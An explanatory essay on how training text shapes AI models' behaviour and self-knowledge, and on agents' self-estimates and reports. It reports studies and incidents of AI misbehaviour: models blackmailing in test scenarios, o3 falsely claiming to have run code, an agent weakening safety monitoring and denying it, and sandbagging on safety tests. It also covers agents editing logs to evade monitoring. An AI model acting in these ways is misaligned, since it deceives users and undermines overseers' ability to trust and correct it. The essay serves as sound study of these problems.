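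As evidence, the post describes tests that gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the chance to behave unethically, for example by blackmailing a developer. Gemini sometimes did so even after recognizing that the situation was artificial, and in one case it wrote, "This perfectly fits the scenario." A model trying to impress its examiners would have behaved well, but a model continuing a story might not. However, the post could have explained good behaviour just as easily, by saying that a well-behaved assistant made the story more plausible. A better test changes only what models read about AI.

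### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this test by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the researchers replaced most of the text about AI, which made up about 9 per cent of the total, with more of the remaining text. For the third and fourth, they added invented news articles, lectures, stories and other documents to the ordinary text. These made up about 1 per cent of each model's training text and described AI systems that behaved badly (third model) or well (fourth model).

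The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it questions that each described a scenario and offered two options. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from textbook material, for which the researchers wrote no documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

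| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even on questions they didn't cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that flattering descriptions of AI can improve a model's behavior than that unflattering ones can worsen it, although the second model's results suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

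Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. According to the self-prediction argument, the assistant will behave as the model predicts. But choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a deception over many steps, and these models were too small to be tested on multi-step deception.

### Whether later training removes the effect

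Developers don't release models in this state. They first train them to be helpful and safe, which might correct their behaviour regardless of how their earlier training data described AI. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same later training, then tested them with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained only on ordinary text. After this training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary-text model, perhaps because the bad examples made such behaviour easier for later training to remove.

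*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reported a stricter test on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about maths, code and similar problems, without any safety training.

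On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies usually did about equally well, with two exceptions. The copy that had read about good behaviour resorted to blackmail less, and the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better on difficult questions about human welfare. When working as agents, all three copies had similar average scores.

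These results support the objection, at least for this kind of document. The models had no safety training, so training on unrelated problems was apparently enough to weaken the effect. In conversation, models that had read either kind of document scored at least as well as models that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the topic more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference from the earlier experiment, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents and Tice and colleagues had found large effects with 500 million.

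### Teaching Claude about its intended character

Anthropic had more success with documents about one particular AI. The company has written a constitution that sets out how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that live up to it. They tested the models in a fictional scenario in which Claude learns that a company executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

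In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions to problems, so the two results don't directly conflict. The effects of a description may last longer if later training rewards the behaviour it describes.

Kutasov and colleagues believe that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it has learned about AI characters, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This is good evidence for the self-prediction argument, because a model with one fixed set of preferences should act the same under any name.

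The researchers also trained Claude on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, and this improved its behaviour more efficiently than describing Claude did. Three million tokens of these conversations improved its behaviour in the test scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled them. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. It may have learned more from explaining why an action was wrong than from reading that Claude wouldn't take it.

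These results do not guarantee that training on good descriptions works in general. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on long descriptions of its good character still resorted to blackmail almost one time in five.

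### Models that learned to think they were incapable

A false description can also make a model perform worse than it could. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained six versions of each model, each on the reactions of someone with a different belief about themselves: that they are incapable, capable, worthless, worthy, unlovable or lovable.

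The researchers then tested the models on situations that called for something other than an immediate reaction, such as explaining why an event had happened. Each situation came with six possible replies, one for each belief. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 31 to 41 per cent of the time.

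The training also affected how models answered factual questions. "Incapable" models were about three to six times as likely as "capable" ones to say "I don't know" to questions they had answered correctly. They evidently still had the knowledge, so their belief that they were incapable was false, but their behavior partly came to match it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the "incapable" models giving up and how much from the "capable" ones trying harder.

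Wu and colleagues' training also changed how the models judged other people. The models judged an invented person called Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, in much the same way as they judged themselves.

### Denying minds to machines and animals

Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious, partly because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found signs in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* that this training also affects what models believe about other minds. They altered the activations of three small models that had already had safety training, without training any denials themselves. One alteration removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, as in the injection experiments with Gemma. The other added a vector that separates claims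 to be conscious from denials.

The models rated how much of a mind various things have, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers also had ratings from 500 people in the United States.

| What they rated | Unaltered models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
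| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

The unaltered models' ratings of technology were close to people's, but their ratings of animals were much lower. Removing the refusal direction brought the animal ratings closer to people's and slightly raised the models' scores for belief in God, from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale. The models did about as well as before on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts.

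The consciousness vector is less convincing as a way to restore human beliefs. With it, the models rated everything at about 7, so they hardly distinguished between people and machines. Their ratings of humans may have stayed the same only because they were already about 7.

Removing the refusal direction also has problems, because it changes much more than what a model says about its own mind. Safety training might have taught the models to be cautious about minds in general, and denying their own consciousness might be just one result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the denials caused the other changes. But their results suggest developers can't assume that training a model to deny having a mind won't change its other beliefs.

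### Repeating a trained statement

A model that has learned to say it has no feelings may say so without checking, and would then give the same answer even if it had them. Claims to have feelings are no more reliable, because a model can copy them from human writing.

*Who Put the I in AI* (2026) cites researchers who argue that a model trained to misrepresent its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. This is too strong as a general rule, since a model could learn one false sentence about itself and still describe its other habits correctly. But training a model to deny one thing may also affect what it reports about other subjects. In the injection experiments, removing the refusal direction also made Gemma report far more of the planted thoughts.

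How much a self-report reveals about a model depends partly on what the training text said. The training text for Betley's models did not describe their trait, so their reports of it must have come from something they learned by being trained on the behaviour. If the text had said that they took risks, they could have repeated that from memory, even if they had since become cautious.

A model can also learn a description without applying it to itself. After training on the constitution documents, Claude models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5. Asking what Claude thinks may test only recall of the documents.

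Training a model on descriptions of itself also makes it hard to tell whether the model is hiding something. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 prefers descriptions of itself as a tool or mechanical process, while Claude models prefer descriptions of a functional agent with consistent intentions. The post suggests that a model that plays down a complex self-model may be a step closer to scheming. But a model that had learned in training to call itself a tool would express the same preference whether or not its self-model was complex.

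## AI agents' estimates of their own abilities and accounts of their own actions

Models trained on the reactions of people who felt incapable gave up on questions they could answer. Language models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor, more often have the opposite problem and take on work they can't do. An agent relies on an estimate of its own abilities when it decides whether to answer a question, ask for more information, delegate the work or start a long task. Afterwards, its users need an accurate account of what it did.

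### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose that success at a task is worth 10, failure costs 20 and declining is worth 0. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, an attempt is worth on average

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points if it succeeds at a task, loses 20 if it fails, and gets nothing if it doesn't try. On average, trying gains points only when the chance of success is above 2/3. An agent that puts its chance at 80 per cent expects to gain 4 points, so it tries. If its real chance is 50 per cent, it loses 5 points on average. An equally large error can be harmless, because an agent that is certain of success when its real chance is 70 per cent still does better by trying.

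The agent's estimate of its chance of success also affects whether it seeks help. Suppose it could delegate the task to another agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 2.5. If it wrongly believes its own chance is 80 per cent, it keeps the task and does 7.5 worse on average than if it had delegated. Similarly, if asking the user a question would raise its chance to 90 per cent, an agent that already estimates its chance at 90 per cent sees no reason to ask.

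Estimates that are right on average aren't enough for an agent to choose tasks well. For example, an agent might be able to do half the tasks it is offered but give each one a 50 per cent chance of success. It would decline them all and earn nothing. If it could tell which half it can do, it would earn an average of 5 per task.

### Forecasting success at coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to solve Python coding tasks. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. Each run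 had nine contracts, and the model could see the results of its earlier attempts.

Over 512 runs, every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing.

Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, which let it use its existing ability to tell tasks apart, though that ability didn't improve. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance of success to tasks it can usually do and 70 per cent to tasks it usually can't. It accepts both, because the break-even point is 50 per cent. If it lowers every estimate by 25 points, to 65 and 45 per cent, it accepts only the first kind. Sonnet 3.5's stated estimates fell only modestly, but Barkan and colleagues infer that the model was strongly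 risk-averse, so this was enough to make it decline many more contracts.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational, given their estimates. The finding is fairly modest, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. But it suggests that the models used their estimates when deciding, and that bad estimates caused most of the bad decisions. The gym members who bought monthly contracts made a similar mistake.

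In these experiments, the models had to make their forecasts without private reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved the whole task before predicting whether they would succeed. Another experiment avoided this restriction by using 499 longer software tasks. The models could make up to 70 tool calls on each task, and after every call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

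Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on a task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the models' forecasts of their own success to improve as they became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. By the later steps, their forecasts distinguished successes from failures less well than at the start. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. A user therefore couldn't count on these agents to recognize a failing task and stop.

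The newest models in the experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current agents may forecast better. Most of the models did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. But the researchers didn't ask a second model to make the same forecasts, so the models may only have recognized which tasks were hard for any model.

Better self-knowledge would also make a dangerous agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which a failed step can lead to detection. They also consider a model that aims for a mediocre score on a safety test to hide its abilities. If the model is overconfident, it accidentally fails questions in addition to those it fails on purpose, so its score may be suspiciously low.

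### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Models face the same decision on a smaller scale whenever someone asks them for a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test they designed for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions. They ask for precise facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models have to answer without searching for anything. The instructions say that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly. The firm then calculates a "hallucination rate":

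wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not answered).

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

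The share of a model's answers that are wrong is much lower than these figures. The table compares the two for the October models. The figures for Opus 5.5 follow from its index score of 48, which is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones.

| | Right, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
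| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but it also had the highest error rate when it gave an answer. If a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20, as in the earlier example, Carbon averages about 4.9 a question, Argon 4.4 and Opus 5.5 3.1. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, Opus 5.5 ranks first.

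A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, or even that it can tell which ones it can answer, because a program that never answered anything would score 0. In September, the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1 per cent, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

A high rate also does not show that a model was aware of guessing, because the model may have been confident in a false answer. It may instead have had some internal sign of doubt and answered anyway, a habit that training could encourage. Jackson and colleagues cite research that attributes this habit to tests that count only right answers, since a guess on such tests can gain a point but never lose one.

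The rate can vary widely between models. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the revised questions, it rose from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The Delegate Game

A model asked how confident it is may give whatever figure sounds appropriate for the question. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, avoids asking by using a method from research on animals. Animals can't state their confidence, but they can skip a trial when they are unsure.

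In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of difficult questions, so that Ackerman knows which ones it gets right. It then reads a record of 50 other questions, with its own answers and a note of whether a teammate got each one right. Finally, it goes through the first set again and either answers each question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the most right answers for the team. A model that can detect what it knows should answer the questions it got right before and pass the rest to the teammate.

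In Ackerman's game, a model could keep a question or pass it to a teammate, and many of the 17 models were somewhat more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly the first time. After adjustment for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between answering a question correctly the first time and keeping it was never above 0.3. It rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model when Ackerman used a more sensitive measure of doubt, how widely the model had originally spread its probabilities over the possible answers. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

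Some models might have had a useful sense of doubt but not acted on it. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, and some models delegated too little even when their teammate had a perfect record. An earlier report on the experiments, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. The same general pattern appeared when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so they probably hadn't just misjudged their teammate.

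Ackerman admits that models could succeed by judging how hard a question looks, without using any internal sign of confidence. Ackerman adjusted for the question's length, its subject and the model's own guess at how many educated people would know the answer, but other cues may remain. Developers may also have taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at, though this training is unlikely to cover the most obscure facts.

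Another possible confound is that, in the main game, the model's next token can be either an answer or the symbol for delegating. If one answer is much more probable than the other options, the model could choose it without assessing its confidence at all. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, then saw the question again before answering it. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

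These results are good evidence that a model's uncertainty can influence its decisions, which is what an agent needs. They are weaker evidence of privileged access, because the experiments did not test how well another model could predict which questions the first would get right.

A model may also be able to judge whether it can answer a question without being able to predict what its answer will be. In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing them the earlier answer. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

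When the instructions for the Delegate Game didn't require a bare answer, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions. It reported the teammate's score fairly accurately, but it had no information about its own score and made one up. In one explanation it cited a score of 11 out of 50 as its reason for delegating, and in another it cited 32 out of 50 as its reason for answering the question itself.

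### Claims to have run code

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published a study of an early version of OpenAI's model o3. The model had no tool for running code in the conversations studied, but it often claimed to have run some. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave one that wasn't prime and described the program it had supposedly used. It then made up explanations for the mistake.

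In another conversation, a user asked how o3 had measured a program's running time. It replied that it had run the program outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro, and copied the numbers into its answer. It gave the laptop's memory, operating system and Python version, and said that no other heavy programs had been running. A human programmer might well give these details, but o3 had no access to such a laptop.

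Transluce generated many more conversations automatically and found similar claims from the older reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. The released version of o3 also made things up. A user quoted in thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* complained that it tried to slip invented information into email drafts.

The researchers suggested that training that rewards only correct answers may encourage guessing, and that imagining a program's output may sometimes help a model find the answer. They also suggested a more specific cause, which is that the software deletes o3's private reasoning after each reply. If a user later asks how it got a number, o3 no longer has that reasoning, and it can either admit this or invent a method. The deletion explains o3's later excuses better than its first claim to have run code, because o3 still had its reasoning when it made that claim.

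Agents that have tools can also misreport how they used them. According to an October 2026 ABC News report, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

### Error, confabulation and lying

When an agent falsely reports that a program passed all its tests, the report can be an error, a confabulation or a lie, and the user can't tell which from the report alone. It is an error if the agent ran the tests and misread the results. It is a confabulation if the agent has no record of running them and wrote that they passed because such reports usually end that way. It is a lie if the agent has information that a test failed and says otherwise so that the user will accept the work.

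Telling a lie from an honest mistake requires knowing what information the agent had when it wrote the report. Its private reasoning sometimes shows this. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a request to o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open web pages, but it didn't tell the user. This is much closer to lying than a false claim made without acknowledging the problem, though it doesn't prove that the model aimed to mislead anyone. Reasoning with no sign of deceit doesn't rule out a lie either, because written reasoning can leave out what produced an answer.

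Experiments can help distinguish honest mistakes, confabulations and lies. If researchers show the agent a clear record of the failed test and ask again, an honest mistake or a confabulation should usually disappear, but a lie may persist. Researchers can also change the agent's incentives. If admitting failure carries no penalty, lies should become rarer, while misreadings of the results should be about as common as before. False reports that nearly always make the agent look good may also suggest lying, but confabulation can produce the same pattern, because most reports in the training text describe work that succeeded.

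OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a version of GPT-5 trained this way hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 per cent of cases on five hallucination tests. It hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9 per cent of cases, and confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened in another 11 per cent.

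The model confessed to about 93 per cent of its hallucinations, but about 22 per cent of its confessions were false. A confession shows that the model can call its answer doubtful when asked, perhaps just by rereading it, but not that it doubted the answer when it gave it. The method also can't uncover mistakes that the model doesn't recognize.

Confabulation seems the best explanation for o3's story about the laptop, because the model had lost its earlier reasoning and its account resembled what a person would say. Its first claims to have run code are harder to classify without the reasoning that came before them. Whether a false claim is an error or a lie matters to developers, because clearer test results might prevent an error but wouldn't stop an agent that gains from lying.

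### Checking what an agent did

A user who only wants to know whether an agent ran the tests can check an activity log instead of relying on the agent's report. The software that carries out the agent's commands can record each command and its result as it happens. The agent writes its report later, from whatever text it still has and from habits it learned in training, so it can write the same report whether or not the tests ran.

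Suppose an agent runs the tests on 90 of 100 jobs and reports this each time. It also falsely reports running them on 6 of the other 10. A user who reads such a report can be about 94 per cent sure that the tests ran, compared with 90 per cent before reading it. A complete log would show which 6 reports were false.

Logs record only what passes through the software that keeps them, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the agent didn't act if it could have acted some other way. In the o3 conversations, the model had no means of running code, so it couldn't have done so outside the log. An agent that can edit its log or switch off the monitoring can make the log as unreliable as its own account, so developers should keep the log on a system that the agent can't change.

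A log of an agent's actions doesn't record why the agent took them, and a long task may produce more entries than anyone will read. The agent's report can still help by showing a reviewer where to look. If an agent says it skipped a failing test near the end of the job, the reviewer can check that step in the log.
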